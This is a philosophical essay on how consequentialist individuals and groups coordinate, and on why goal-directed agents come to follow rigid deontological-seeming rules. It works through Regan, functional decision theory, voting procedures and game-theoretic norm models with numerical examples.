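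Cooperation in this sense requires suitable motives and beliefs as well as the right act. Suppose Poof is selfish and pushes only because he wrongly thinks it will benefit him. If Whiff pushes too, together they produce 10, but they haven't cooperated.

If Whiff and Poof both satisfy the theory, each has correctly identified the other as a cooperator. Their best joint plan is for both to push, so they do. If neither pushes, at least one has failed to satisfy the theory, perhaps because he was unwilling to cooperate or misjudged the other. If Poof is unwilling to cooperate and won't push, Whiff is a group of one, and his best plan is not to push.

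A decision rule cannot fully represent this theory, because it only returns options. Whiff's options are to push or not to push, but whether he acts rightly under cooperative utilitarianism also depends on how he arrived at his choice. We can still apply the same-outcome test to the combinations that a group of successful cooperators might choose. They always get the best available outcome, so the group can fail only by treating tied combinations differently. Regan's second table contains such a tie, because the outcome is 4 units whichever of the two pushes alone. The group passes if the cooperators might settle on either combination, but it fails if they have a custom that Whiff pushes in such cases, even though the custom doesn't make the outcome worse.

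An obvious objection is that this procedure is too complicated for anyone to follow. Regan accepts that people would need a shortcut. For example, they could identify those who seem willing to cooperate, estimate what the rest will do, and carry out their own part of the best plan. In a large group, they would need to estimate only how many people are willing, not which ones.

A harder problem is that the theory requires an agent to have true beliefs about other people's thinking, even when she may have no evidence for them. Regan replies that act-utilitarianism too can require an act that the agent has no way of identifying. He says she can satisfy act-utilitarianism as long as she could perform the act, and his own theory as long as she could hold the belief. But suppose Poof will cooperate only if Whiff believes Poof won't. Then whatever Whiff believes about whether Poof will cooperate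 is false, so Whiff cannot satisfy the theory. Regan admits that this is a genuine difficulty, but says that such cases are rare and that any plausible adaptable theory would have the same trouble.

Regan's definition of adaptability also leaves out the resources that deliberation uses, since it counts only the consequences of the acts that agents choose. If checking each other's reasoning used up resources worth 5 units, Whiff and Poof would end up with 5 units, less than if they had neither checked nor pushed. Regan thinks this damages his case only slightly. I think it is a larger concession for a consequentialist, since deliberating has consequences too.

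### Multi-Agent Consequentialism

Baum looks for a solution within act-consequentialism. He introduces the problem with an example from 2022, when Germany's economics minister asked companies and households to save gas after Russia invaded Ukraine. Critics replied that one household's savings were negligible. If they were right, each household could justifiably leave its heating on, although households together ought to turn it down.

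He argues that consequentialist theories have gaps when several agents' choices combine, and that people have filled these gaps badly. His own theory, Multi-Agent Consequentialism, generalises act-consequentialism to several agents by adding principles based on game theory. He compares several candidate principles, including familiar criteria for choosing when the result depends on others. These criteria can give different answers for Whiff and Poof. If Whiff judges each act by the best result it could lead to, pushing is better, with 10 against 6. If he judges by the worst result, the acts tie at 0. If he weighs the results by their probabilities, pushing is better only if Poof is more than 37.5% likely to push.

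Regan's proof limits what any such addition can achieve. If an act-oriented theory guarantees 10 when both agents satisfy it, it must forbid at least one of them to hold back when the other holds back. That agent must then push alone, which produces 0 instead of 6. Judging acts by their best possible result has this drawback.

Baum concludes that an improved theory can guarantee the best joint results in a broad class of cases but not in another class, which he considers particularly relevant. He argues that consequentialists can accept this and should aim for a "reasonable" moral harmony. He also sets aside cases in which individually negligible effects add up to serious harm. This omission is substantial because the critics of the gas appeal thought they were describing such a case.

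### Changing what depends on the choice

Act-utilitarians usually hold everyone else's behaviour fixed when they evaluate an act. Greene and Levinstein, in *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides*, still evaluate acts but drop this assumption. In one example, Molly thinks Stephen would make a better president than his rival, but her vote is very unlikely to decide the election and getting to the polls is inconvenient. Under *causal decision theory*, where only an act's effects count, the rational choice may be to stay at home. If all Stephen's supporters reasoned like this, he could lose.

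*Evidential decision theory* instead evaluates an act by how good an outcome it is evidence for. The two theories have different implications when Aomame plays a prisoner's dilemma against her psychological twin, who is in another room. Aomame's choice can't cause her twin to do anything, so according to causal decision theory she should defect. But her cooperating would be strong evidence that her twin will cooperate too, so according to evidential decision theory she should cooperate.

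Greene and Levinstein think evidence is the wrong kind of connection for moral purposes. Suppose Stephen is likely to win only if an economic depression is already inevitable. Molly's vote for him would be evidence that similar people are voting for him too, and therefore that a depression is coming. Evidential decision theory could then imply that she should not vote, although staying at home would do nothing to prevent the depression. If she is already certain that his other supporters will vote, her own vote gives her no new evidence about them, so the theory permits her to stay at home.

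They turn to *functional decision theory*, which asks what would happen if the agent's decision procedure produced a particular output. The expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = Σₛ Pr(s would hold if my procedure output a) · u(a, s),

where s ranges over possible states of the world and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in state s. Aomame's twin uses the same procedure, so if it told Aomame to cooperate, it would tell her twin to cooperate too. A depression that is already inevitable would come whatever the procedure told Molly. Greene and Levinstein combine this decision theory with a moral ranking of outcomes and call the result *generalized act consequentialism*. If Whiff and Poof use the same procedure, they compare 10 with 6 and push.

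People rarely use identical procedures, so the theory needs a parameter for how similar two procedures must be for their outputs to vary together. A moral theorist can adjust it to match her convictions. Greene and Levinstein consider this an advantage, because "everyone" in "What if everyone did that?" might mean Stephen's supporters or all voters. Yet they criticise rule-consequentialists, who judge acts by rules with good general effects, for arbitrarily assuming that 90% of people accept the rules. Choosing the parameter to get the desired verdicts seems open to the same criticism.

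A shared procedure can also be a disadvantage. In Regan's second table, agents who must act alike can get only 3 or 0, so they both push and get 3. Two ordinary act-utilitarians who both acted rightly would get 4. Greene and Levinstein mention a more complicated version of functional decision theory, which selects a whole function from inputs to acts and can solve some coordination problems. It could help here if the agents had different inputs, for instance because each knew his own name.

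### Whether replicas pass the test

Nardo makes a similar change to the Nash sum, in a passage labelled speculative. In a shared task g, Whiff normally faces g(−, b), with Poof's choice b held fixed. For exact replicas who reason evidentially, Nardo replaces this with the task that assigns g(a, a) to each option a, because each replica's choice is evidence that the other will choose the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such replicas expect 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so they cooperate.

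Suppose Angelica and Tommy are replicas. Each child gets one cookie if both stay awake or both sleep, so each child finds either option acceptable. Taken literally, Nardo's formula then accepts all four combinations, including the one where only Tommy is awake and gets them into trouble, because it applies to each child's option separately. We have to add the condition that replicas make the same choice. The pair then accepts either both staying awake or both sleeping, and passes the test it failed before.

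Whether replicas always pass depends on what we count as the pair's options. If Whiff pushing alone were also worth 10 in Regan's first table, replicas would still compare 10 for both pushing with 6 for neither, so they would both push. If "only Whiff pushes" counts as an option, the pair then fails because it has accepted one option worth 10 and rejected another.

But exact replicas could never act on that option. If we count only the combinations in which they act alike, the pair must pass whenever its members do. The earlier groups failed because a member could face different tasks in two combinations with the same outcome. Replicas face the same task whichever combination they choose, so a rule that treats equal outcomes alike in that task also treats the corresponding combinations alike. If Whiff and Poof are only similar, one of them might push alone, and we can no longer leave that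 combination out.

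## Whether the group's rule is deontological

Angelica and Tommy's group rule fails the same-outcome test because it accepts both children staying awake but rejects both sleeping. "Always tutor" fails too, and Mara could follow that rule out of habit. We can't tell whether the group rule's failure has anything to do with deontology without knowing what else a deontological rule would do.

### Three marks of a deontological rule

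A constraint like the surgeon's ban on killing has three features that we can look for in a pattern of choice:

- *It bans a type of act.* The rule rejects killing in every task where killing is an option, whatever the payoffs, at least until they become extreme.
- *It does not minimise violations.* The rule rejects killing one person even when this would prevent five killings.
- *Its aims are agent-relative and concern the agent's own conduct.* "That I do not kill" is an aim of this kind. An egoist's aims also differ from agent to agent, but they concern her own welfare.

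The qualification about extreme payoffs allows for *threshold deontology*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one may not torture an innocent person to save two others but may do so to save a thousand. On a sliding-scale version, the threshold is higher for worse wrongs. According to the encyclopedia, this version may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that gives extra weight to the agent's own acts. A rule with all three features could therefore still belong to someone like Omar, who ranks outcomes by his own lies, though a rule that lacks them is a poor candidate for deontology.

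Some deontologists would object to requiring agent-relative aims. *Patient-centred* theories start from the victim's rights, such as the right not to be used as a means without consent, and some of their defenders say these rights give everyone the same reasons. This makes it hard to explain why one may not violate John's right in order to stop other people from violating Mary's and Susan's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that these theories do better if each person has a duty not to use John through her own actions, which makes the duty agent-relative after all.

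### A less tempting theft

The cases and tables in the next three subsections are original and do not come from the published literature.

If Angelica and Tommy's rule contains a ban, it is presumably a ban on both of them sleeping at once. Suppose a second cookie would make Angelica ill, so that being awake alone is worth 0.5 to her instead of 2. She then no longer gains by waking up while Tommy sleeps, and Tommy never gained by waking alone, so both sleeping becomes an equilibrium alongside both staying awake. Whether the pair rules out sleeping therefore depends on the payoffs.

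This isn't a ban with a threshold either. A threshold deontologist lifts a ban when obeying it would be disastrous, but here both combinations still bring one cookie each. The only change is the value of a theft that happens in neither combination.

Without a ban, we can't ask whether the pair would break it to prevent more violations. Each child's aim is agent-relative, but only in the way an egoist's is, since each wants cookies for themselves. Ann and Ben shared a single goal, so their aims weren't agent-relative, yet their group rule still failed the test.

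### Six people with a veto

Other groups pass the test and nevertheless act like deontologists. Return to Transplant, and suppose the surgeon will operate only if all six patients agree. Each cares only about their own survival, which is worth 1, and death is worth 0. The healthy patient's payoff comes first:

| Option | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Leave the healthy patient alone (the default) | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
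| Kill him and use his organs | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The healthy patient uses his veto, so the group refuses to kill one person to save five. Now suppose that five murderers, rather than illness, will kill the other five unless the surgeon kills the same patient. The payoffs are the same and the patient vetoes the killing again, so the group refuses to commit one killing to prevent five. It would still refuse if a million lives were at stake, which makes it stricter than a threshold deontologist.

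We can write the group's rule as a function. If d is the default option and uᵢ(x) is what member i gets from option x, the group may choose any option in

V(u) = {x ∈ X : uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(d) for every member i}.

The rule is formally consequentialist because, within a task, whether it returns x depends only on the payoffs from x. It is context-dependent because the acceptable payoffs depend on what the default leads to. Mara's rule of accepting anything that pays at least as well as tutoring had the same structure.

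The group's resemblance to a deontologist disappears when we change the case:

| Situation | The group's verdict | A typical deontologist's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon will kill the healthy patient unless all six agree to stop her | Let her kill him, since the other five veto stopping her | Stop her |
| A trolley is heading for five members, and turning it would kill the sixth | Don't turn it | Turning it is permissible |
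| The healthy patient is an outsider without a veto, and the five dying patients decide | Kill him | Don't kill him |
| All six will die unless the surgeon kills one particular member | Kill him, since he loses nothing | Deontologists disagree |

In the last case, some deontologists think it matters that the victim would have died anyway, while those who object to using people think it does not. The other three rows show that the group has no ban on killing. Its rule protects members from ending up worse off than they would be by default, which happens to prevent a killing in the original case.

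The verdict also depends on what the members want and know. If all six cared about the total number of survivors, killing would be worth 5 to each of them and refusing would be worth 1, so they would all agree to it. The healthy patient would then be a volunteer, and a deontologist who objects only to using people without their consent might allow it. Someone who thinks one must never kill the innocent would not. Even six selfish people would agree if they voted before knowing who would fall ill, because killing would raise each member's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. (John Harsanyi argued along similar lines that people agreeing on a social contract would choose utilitarianism.)

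A narrower veto comes closer to deontology. On patient-centred theories, killing the healthy patient uses his body to save the others, but turning the trolley doesn't use the man on the side track, because the five would be saved even if the track were empty. Suppose each member can veto only the use of their own body, and a bystander could kill the same man either by turning the trolley onto him or by pushing him into its path. The payoffs would be the same, but the man could veto only the push. The group's rule would then fail the same-outcome test because it bans a type of act, using a member without consent. But the ban comes from whoever decided what members could veto, not from the members' consequentialism.

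Whether a group passes the test can also depend on what we count as its options. With the original veto, the group passes if its options are to kill or not to kill. It fails if its options are combinations of votes and we ask which combinations are Nash equilibria. The healthy patient survives whether the only no vote is his or a dying patient's, but only the first combination is an equilibrium. Nobody can do better by changing their vote in the first, while in the second the dying patient could save himself by switching to yes.

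### Majority voting

If a majority could authorise the operation, five patients would outvote the sixth and the surgeon would kill him. The majority rule returns every option that no other option defeats, where one option defeats another if more members prefer it. This rule compares only payoffs, so it is formally consequentialist. It is also context-independent, since the options it returns depend only on which payoffs are achievable.

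It does not always maximise a ranking, however. Suppose Mara, Omar and a third stallholder, Priya, have £6 to share and are considering three ways of dividing it:

| Division | Mara | Omar | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £3 | £1 | £2 |
| Green | £2 | £3 | £1 |
| Blue | £1 | £2 | £3 |

Mara and Priya prefer red to green, Mara and Omar prefer green to blue, and Omar and Priya prefer blue to red. Every division loses to another, so the rule selects none. The group's preferences are cyclic, like Maurice's, although no member's are.

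The three could instead take the divisions two at a time, each voting for whichever pays them more. If they start with red and green, red wins and then loses to blue. If they start with green and blue, green wins and then loses to red. The same divisions are feasible in both cases, but the group chooses a different one in each, so it violates Hammond's condition for decision trees. Any of the three would satisfy that condition when deciding alone.

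The next table compares majority voting and the veto with two earlier procedures, Nash equilibrium between maximisers ("Nash play") and maximising the members' total payoff ("sum-maximising").

| | Nash play | Sum-maximising | Majority | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the same-outcome test? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Context-independent? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximises a fixed ranking? | No | Yes | No | No |
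| Bans a type of act? | No | No | No | No |
| Refuses to kill one to prevent five killings? | Depends on who can act | No | No | Yes, if the victim has a veto |
| Aims concern the group's own conduct? | No | No | No | No |

Under Nash play, the killing happens if one of the five can carry it out alone, and doesn't happen if the healthy patient can lock his door. The last row is the same for every procedure because none of them gives the group an aim such as "that we do not kill". Suppose either the group's own surgeon or a surgeon from another hospital will kill the healthy patient, and the other five will live in either case. The sum-maximising, majority and veto groups treat these options alike because the payoffs are the same. Under Nash play, the group has no aims beyond those of its individual members.

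Failing the same-outcome test is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for acting like a deontologist. Nash play can fail the test without prohibiting any action, and the veto group refuses to kill even though its rule passes the test.

### Recording who did what

Angelica and Tommy pass the test as a pair if the tracked outcome includes who slept. Each child still passes under this description, so the contrast between consequentialist individuals and a non-consequentialist group disappears.

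Recording who slept makes it look as if the pair cared about sleeping. Another description also makes them pass but suggests a different interpretation. Define a child's *regret* as the amount they could have gained by changing only their own choice. Angelica's regret comes first:

| Combination | Regrets if the theft is worth 2 | Regrets if the theft is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both awake | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
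| Only Angelica awake | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1 |
| Only Tommy awake | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Both asleep | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

The pair accepts exactly the combinations in which both regrets are zero. This follows from the definition of a Nash equilibrium, so it holds for every group of maximisers in every task. By contrast, the rule "the pair accepts one cookie each unless both children sleep" is correct in the original game but wrong when the theft is worth 0.5. The standard that fits the pair's behaviour across tasks depends on what each child could have gained, without reference to any type of act.

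One could object that a regret isn't a consequence, because it concerns something that did not happen, and the children's grandmother could not discover the regret by counting the cookies in the morning. If we exclude regrets for this reason, the pair fails the test again, but we still have no reason to attribute a ban to the pair.

### Whether the group has a rule at all

A group rule in the formal sense specifies which combinations of choices a set of agents may end up with, and it doesn't require anyone to decide for the group. Angelica decides whether Angelica sleeps, Tommy decides whether Tommy does, and "both awake" is a prediction about the two of them. In matching pennies, the group rule returns no combination, yet the players still show their coins. It would be odd to say that the pair had refused every option, since only the method of prediction has failed.

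Some groups more plausibly make decisions. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarises a position that he and the philosopher Philip Pettit defend in a book. They argue that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, to groups as well as individuals, although group agency has individualistic foundations. Their examples include courts, political parties and expert committees. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion that something is an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as having beliefs and desires and acting rationally on them.

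Angelica and Tommy do not meet this criterion. If we treated them as a single agent who wanted cookies for both of them, we would expect that agent to be indifferent between both children sleeping and both staying awake. To predict that they will not both sleep, we have to consider what Angelica would gain by getting up.

A committee that decides whether to give an academic tenure is a more plausible case. Its three members agree that she should get it if and only if she is both a good researcher and a good teacher:

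| Member | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Give her tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Karl | Yes | No | No |
| Lena | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three members has consistent views, but the majority view is inconsistent, so the same opinions lead to different decisions under different voting procedures. The candidate gets tenure if the committee votes on her research and teaching and accepts what follows, but not if it votes directly on tenure.

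List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. When the questions are logically connected, no procedure can always give complete and consistent answers if it accepts any consistent opinions from the members, gives each member's opinions equal weight, and settles every question in the same way, by the members' opinions on that question alone. List and Pettit favour giving up the last requirement. The group may then adopt a view that most of its members reject, and they conclude that the members' attitudes alone can't explain what the group does.

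Critics who think that only individuals are agents reply that the members can vote strategically. Suppose Karl and Lena care only about denying a candidate tenure. If the committee votes on her research and teaching separately, Karl can say that she is a poor researcher and Lena that she is a poor teacher, although neither believes it. A majority then votes against her on both, and the committee denies her tenure, as it would in a direct vote. The result depends on what Karl and Lena want, so the choice of procedure makes no difference if they vote this way.

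Strategic voting can give a group a view that none of its members holds. In one of the critics' examples, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, so they vote against the claim that emissions cause warming to deprive the party of a reason to act. The party therefore officially denies what all its members believe. A rational agent is supposed to form beliefs from the evidence, but only what the members want can explain the party's mistake.

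This objection is strong when members care mainly about particular results and know roughly how the others will vote. It is weaker when they want the committee to reach the right answer, because they have less reason to lie about their opinions. So how far a committee is an agent may depend on how sincere its members are. When they all vote strategically, the committee is more like Angelica and Tommy than its formal procedure suggests.

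This matters for deontology because a constraint is a duty someone has not to do something. Philosophers have usually assumed that groups which aren't agents have either both abilities and obligations or neither. One could also hold that they have abilities without obligations. On that view, Angelica and Tommy are able to sleep at the same time, but the pair could not have duties, even if each child could. Calling the pair deontological would then be a mistake, even if its behaviour had all three marks.

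A hospital committee whose constitution forbids taking organs without consent is a better candidate. Unlike the veto group, it would protect an outsider who had no vote, and it would still refuse if every member wanted the operation. But this depends on the members voting as the constitution requires, even when they would prefer the result of breaking it.

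## How goal-directed agents come to follow fixed rules

It isn't obvious why members of a hospital committee who care about results would adopt a rule against taking organs without consent, or keep to it afterwards. Some people adopt fixed rules on purpose because they expect this to work better than judging each case. Others never choose a rule, but find that they get better results by doing what everyone around them does.

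Three claims about a rule are distinct: that it has good results, that people follow it because of those results, and that people treat it as binding in itself. A ban on lying may help a market flourish even if the stallholders obey it out of habit. A stallholder who obeys it to protect her reputation may lie when she is about to retire and no longer needs that reputation. Only someone who would obey the ban even if it did no good has the attitude that deontologists describe.

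### Choosing a code by its results

*Rule-consequentialists* choose rules solely by how good their consequences are, and consider an act wrong if those rules forbid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) traces the idea to George Berkeley, who argued in 1712 that the public good should determine the rules, but that people should then act according to those rules. Its best-known recent defender is Brad Hooker.

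Few consequentialists want people to calculate before every act. People often don't know what the consequences will be, and finding out can take more time and effort than the decision is worth. They also make mistakes, particularly in their own favour.

A more disputed argument concerns what other people expect. Suppose Mara lies whenever she thinks a lie would do more good overall, and her customers know it. They can't rely on her word about a bicycle frame even when she is telling the truth, so honest sales become harder. Harsanyi argued that trust would break down in a society of such people, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not. In support of Singer and Lewis, a consequentialist would count damage to trust among the harms of a lie. But a lie that nobody discovers does no such damage, and Mara's customers know that, so they still have reason to doubt her.

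Most act-consequentialists therefore recommend rules such as "Don't lie" for everyday use, while still holding that an act is wrong if another would have done more good. Hooker's theory instead makes breaking the rule wrong even when breaking it would do more good. Both views claim that the rule has good results, which gives people who care about results a reason to adopt it.

The theory has to specify how to compare codes. On one formulation, the right code is the one with the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it. It refers to acceptance, and not just obedience, because knowing that others accept a rule can reassure people. It specifies a majority rather than everyone because a society in which everybody obeyed would have no use for rules about punishment. The comparison also counts the burden of teaching each code. Suppose a simple code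 would be worth n once people had accepted it, and a more demanding one n + 5. If the burden of teaching them is 1 and 7 respectively, the simple code is better, with a net value of n − 1 compared with n − 2.

A code selected in this way would probably include a rule against harming innocent people. That rule would have the three marks of a deontological rule, unless the code made an exception for harm that prevents more harm.

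### Exceptions and disasters

Critics focus on exceptions to the rules. If stealing would do more good in some situation, then "Don't steal, except in that situation" seems to be a better rule than "Don't steal". We can add an exception for every such situation until the rules require exactly what act-consequentialism requires. Rule-consequentialism then *collapses* into the simpler theory and has no point.

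The reply is that we should compare rules by the effects of teaching and accepting them. A rule against stealing that has dozens of exceptions is hard to learn. It also tempts people to decide that an exception covers them when they want to steal, and because everyone knows this, they feel less secure about their property. So the best code has fairly short rules, and following them will sometimes produce less good than breaking them.

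This is a good reply for human beings, but it depends on facts about them. If people learned quickly and never deceived themselves, they could manage a much longer list of exceptions, and the best code for them would be closer to act-consequentialism. Some critics object to this dependence because they think certain moral rules hold necessarily, whereas rule-consequentialism justifies them only as long as human nature and circumstances stay roughly as they are.

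A code designed for a society that mostly accepts it can also be a bad guide for someone whose neighbours don't accept it. Regan's Whiff, for example, would get a bad result by pushing his button alone. Rule-consequentialists answer that the best code includes a rule to prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. This rule applies only when very much is at stake, so agents still aren't required to lie whenever a lie would do slightly more good. But the rule makes the code resemble threshold deontology, and it is just as hard to say where the threshold is.

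The other standard objection is that the theory is incoherent. If the point of having rules is to do as much good as possible, it seems inconsistent to obey one when breaking it would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the theory doesn't require doing as much good as possible. It requires only that we select rules by their consequences and use those rules to determine what is wrong. A rule-consequentialist doesn't need to aim at doing the most good either. She might want above all to act in ways she can defend impartially, and think that following the best code lets her do so.

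That answer removes the inconsistency, but it assumes an agent whose deepest aim is to act defensibly, not simply to produce good results. Some arguments for the theory suppose instead that she started from a commitment to good results and adopted the code to serve it. If so, the objection still applies whenever she is sure that breaking a rule would do more good. In those cases, she has to treat the code as binding for reasons other than those that led her to adopt it.

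### Maxims for agents with little time

An agent who cares only about results can also keep to a rule because working out when to break it would take too long. Agrawal and Danks, in *Maxim Consequentialism for Bounded Agents*, compare moral maxims to the advice chess players follow, such as "control the centre". Players rely on such advice because they can't examine every line of play. But a player who sees a forced checkmate in three moves will give up the centre to get it.

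Their model assumes that act-consequentialism is correct about which acts are right, and asks how someone with limited time should decide. Suppose following a maxim yields 0. Overriding it is equally likely to gain 2N or to lose 2N, and the agent can find out which by thinking for a time t. If she discovers a gain, she will override the maxim, and if she discovers a loss, she will follow it and get 0. The value of thinking is therefore

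½ × 2N + ½ × 0 = N,

and she should think only if N is greater than the cost of the time. If thinking costs 3 and the possible gain or loss is 2, then N is 1 and she should follow the maxim at once. If the possible gain or loss is 20, then N is 10 and she should stop to consider.

In one of their examples, a friend asks you where his weapon is, and you would rather he didn't have it. Ordinarily it may not be worth reconsidering the maxim against lying, but it clearly is worth reconsidering if he has become ill and you believe he will hurt someone.

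Agrawal and Danks argue that this avoids rule-worship, because the agent breaks the maxim when enough is at stake, and avoids collapse, because she usually doesn't calculate at all. One objection is that deciding whether to think also takes thought. They reply that people only approximate the value of thinking, and cite evidence that people adjust how much they deliberate. They leave open exactly how people make the approximation.

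The model can explain why people keep following a maxim in cases where the reason for it is absent. Consider Russian roulette, with a five-in-six chance of a thrill worth 1 and a one-in-six chance of death, worth −1,000,000,000. Someone who judges the gamble by imagining ten rounds at random has a 16% chance of never imagining the death, and so of accepting. If she deliberately gives extreme outcomes more weight, a single imagined round will almost always make her refuse. A strong aversion to the whole type of act is therefore a sensible response to rare disasters. If someone then describes a case in which the disaster can't happen, she may condemn the act anyway, because working through the details would gain her little. Agrawal and Danks use this to explain why participants in a well-known experiment condemned a case of incest that the psychologists had designed to be harmless, and then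 struggled to say what was wrong with it.

In this model, Mara has no reason to reconsider her maxim against lying in the long-lesson task, because a lie would earn her nothing extra. She still fails the same-outcome test if we track only money, even though she cares only about results and the time it takes to work them out. When a lie would earn her enough, she reconsiders, like the less scrupulous of Hedges and colleagues' honest agents.

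This is good support for the claim that people follow some rules because of their results. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) provides further experimental evidence. But a maxim of this kind isn't binding in itself. If Mara knew for certain, and without effort, that telling one lie would prevent five others, she would tell it. The philosopher R. M. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited powers of thought, who could work out every case and would never need intuitive principles, but a deontologist's ban on killing is supposed to apply even to an archangel.

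### How a threshold unravels

Mara could have a maxim that nobody else shares, but a community's rules also need people who will enforce them. Enforcement can favour rules about types of act, even when no one chose those rules with enforcement in mind.

Many countries observe a norm against chemical weapons, but none against killing more than a certain number of civilians, although the deaths are presumably what the norm is meant to prevent. Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018), in *Why norms are categorical*, explain this by supposing that nobody wants to punish alone. Say that France and the United States each have to decide whether to impose sanctions on a government, without consulting each other first. These are the payoffs to either country in their numerical example:

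| | The other imposes sanctions | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Impose sanctions | 4 | 0 |
| Don't | 2 | 4 |

If a country thinks the other will impose sanctions with probability q, it expects 4q from joining in and 2q + 4(1 − q) from staying out. Joining in is better only if q is above two-thirds.

Now suppose the norm is to punish any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians. Each country has its own estimate of the deaths, which may be slightly too high or too low. If the American estimate is exactly 1%, the French one is as likely to be below 1% as above it. The United States therefore thinks France is only 50% likely to act. It expects a payoff of 2 from imposing sanctions and 3 from doing nothing, so it does nothing. It also does nothing if its estimate is a little above 1%, because the chance that France will act is still less than two-thirds.

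France can reason in the same way, so neither country will act on an estimate just over 1%. This effectively raises the threshold, perhaps to 1.1%. But a country whose estimate is exactly 1.1% now faces the same problem as a country at 1% did before, so it does nothing either. The threshold keeps rising until no number of deaths leads to sanctions. If the payoffs made a country willing to act when the other was, say, 40% likely to join in, the threshold would fall instead, until both countries imposed sanctions whatever the number. (Hoffman and colleagues reverse these two directions when they describe their computer simulations, which conflicts with the rest of their argument.) The countries can't preserve the norm by agreeing to ask only whether the estimate is above or below 1%, since each would still know when its own estimate was close to 1%.

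A norm against chemical weapons doesn't unravel, because no report from a country's inspectors leaves it close to indifferent between imposing sanctions and doing nothing. Suppose that governments use such weapons in one conflict in five, and that each country's inspectors are wrong 5% of the time. If the American inspectors find traces, the chance that the French inspectors have found them too is 79%, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so the United States imposes sanctions. If the Americans find nothing, the chance that the French have found something is about 6%, so the United States does nothing.

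The result has exceptions. Thresholds can survive when people don't need one another's support, as when someone decides whom to date by height, or when a single agency enforces a limit on pollution. They can also survive when everyone sees the same measurement. For example, Harvard students could have a norm of wearing flip-flops only when the large public thermometer shows at least 95 degrees. If harm comes in a few distinct levels, a threshold between two of them may also hold. With ten levels and errors of at most one level, it holds as long as the probability each witness requires is between one-third and two-thirds. With twenty levels and errors of up to two, that range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6.

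The surviving norm looks much more like a constraint than Angelica and Tommy's supposed ban on sleeping did. The witnesses punish the use of chemical weapons however many people the weapons kill, and even if other weapons would have killed more. Hoffman and colleagues argue that the same reasoning explains why rights against torture are absolute. If a rule permitted torture whenever it prevented more suffering than it caused, witnesses would have to agree about two uncertain quantities. The norm still depends on the witnesses' own payoffs. If each witness needed to be more than 79% sure of the other's support, nobody would punish the use of chemical weapons either.

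The model explains less well why one may not kill to prevent several killings. "Don't kill, unless it prevents a killing" is also a rule about types of act, and it could survive if witnesses could reliably tell whether a killing had prevented another. The model therefore rules out this exception only where witnesses can't reliably tell.

None of this implies that the norm has good results. A norm that tracked the actual harm would do better if people could sustain it, and sharp categories can support terrible norms as easily as good ones. Hoffman and colleagues' examples include the "one-drop" rule, which classified anyone with a Black ancestor as Black in the segregated American South. The model supports the claim that people enforce a rule because of results, specifically what happens to them if they act with or without the others. Hoffman and colleagues add that attitudes people acquire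 in such settings may also shape their moral intuitions elsewhere. This could lead people to see the rule as binding in itself, but it is a conjecture and not part of the proof.

### Taking the same side

In 2013, the psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban proposed that moral rules help bystanders coordinate when they take sides in a quarrel. Suppose Mara and Omar quarrel, and ten other stallholders have to take sides. If everyone backs the stronger party, the fight is short, but the strong can then bully whomever they like. If everyone backs their own friends, they may split five against five, and the quarrel grows. They could instead side against whoever has broken a rule. If all ten know the rule and can see who broke it, they end up on the same side, whoever their friends are.

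For this purpose the rule has to concern what people did, because bystanders who judged by overall welfare could easily disagree, and each might decide that his friend's welfare mattered most. Exactly what the rule forbids matters much less. That would explain why people condemn acts that harm nobody, which is awkward for any theory that moral rules exist to produce good results. As with the norm on chemical weapons, the benefit goes to the people who take sides. On this account they need not know about the benefit, and they may sincerely think they are siding with the person who is in the right.

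### Excuses that nobody can check

Rigid rules can also protect cooperation from people who invent excuses. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) begins with the example of two flatmates who share the housework. Letting either of them skip a turn when ill or overworked would be efficient. But if Alice says she is overworked, Bob can't tell whether she is just feeling lazy. With a fixed rota, missing a turn counts against her whatever her reason.

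In the model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common project, and others then decide whether to trust them. Contributing normally lowers the contributor's payoff by 0.5 and gives other people 0.75. For someone in hardship it lowers her payoff by 2, so it would be better overall if she didn't contribute. Being trusted is worth 2. People differ in patience, measured from 0 to 1 by how much they value a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now.

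Under a flexible norm, people still trust someone who seems to have a good excuse. Suppose a person who shirks without one has a 40% chance of passing it off as hardship. She then loses the next person's trust only 60% of the time, so contributing is worthwhile only if her patience is at least 0.5/(0.6 × 2), or about 0.42. Under a rigid norm, she always loses that trust if she shirks, so a patience of 0.5/2 = 0.25 is enough. People whose patience is between 0.25 and 0.42 therefore contribute under the rigid norm but shirk and make excuses under the flexible one.

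The drawback is that very patient people, those with patience above about 0.67 with these numbers, now contribute even in hardship, giving up 2 for a benefit of 0.75. Lie-Panis and colleagues call this a trade-off between efficiency and robustness. When most people are patient and excuses are hard to fake, only the flexible norm survives. As patience falls and faking gets easier, people with excuses become too risky to trust, and cooperation is possible only under the rigid norm. If people are impatient enough, cooperation fails under both norms. The model therefore predicts more rigid rules among strangers than among friends, and for excuses such as stress, which are harder to verify than a broken leg.

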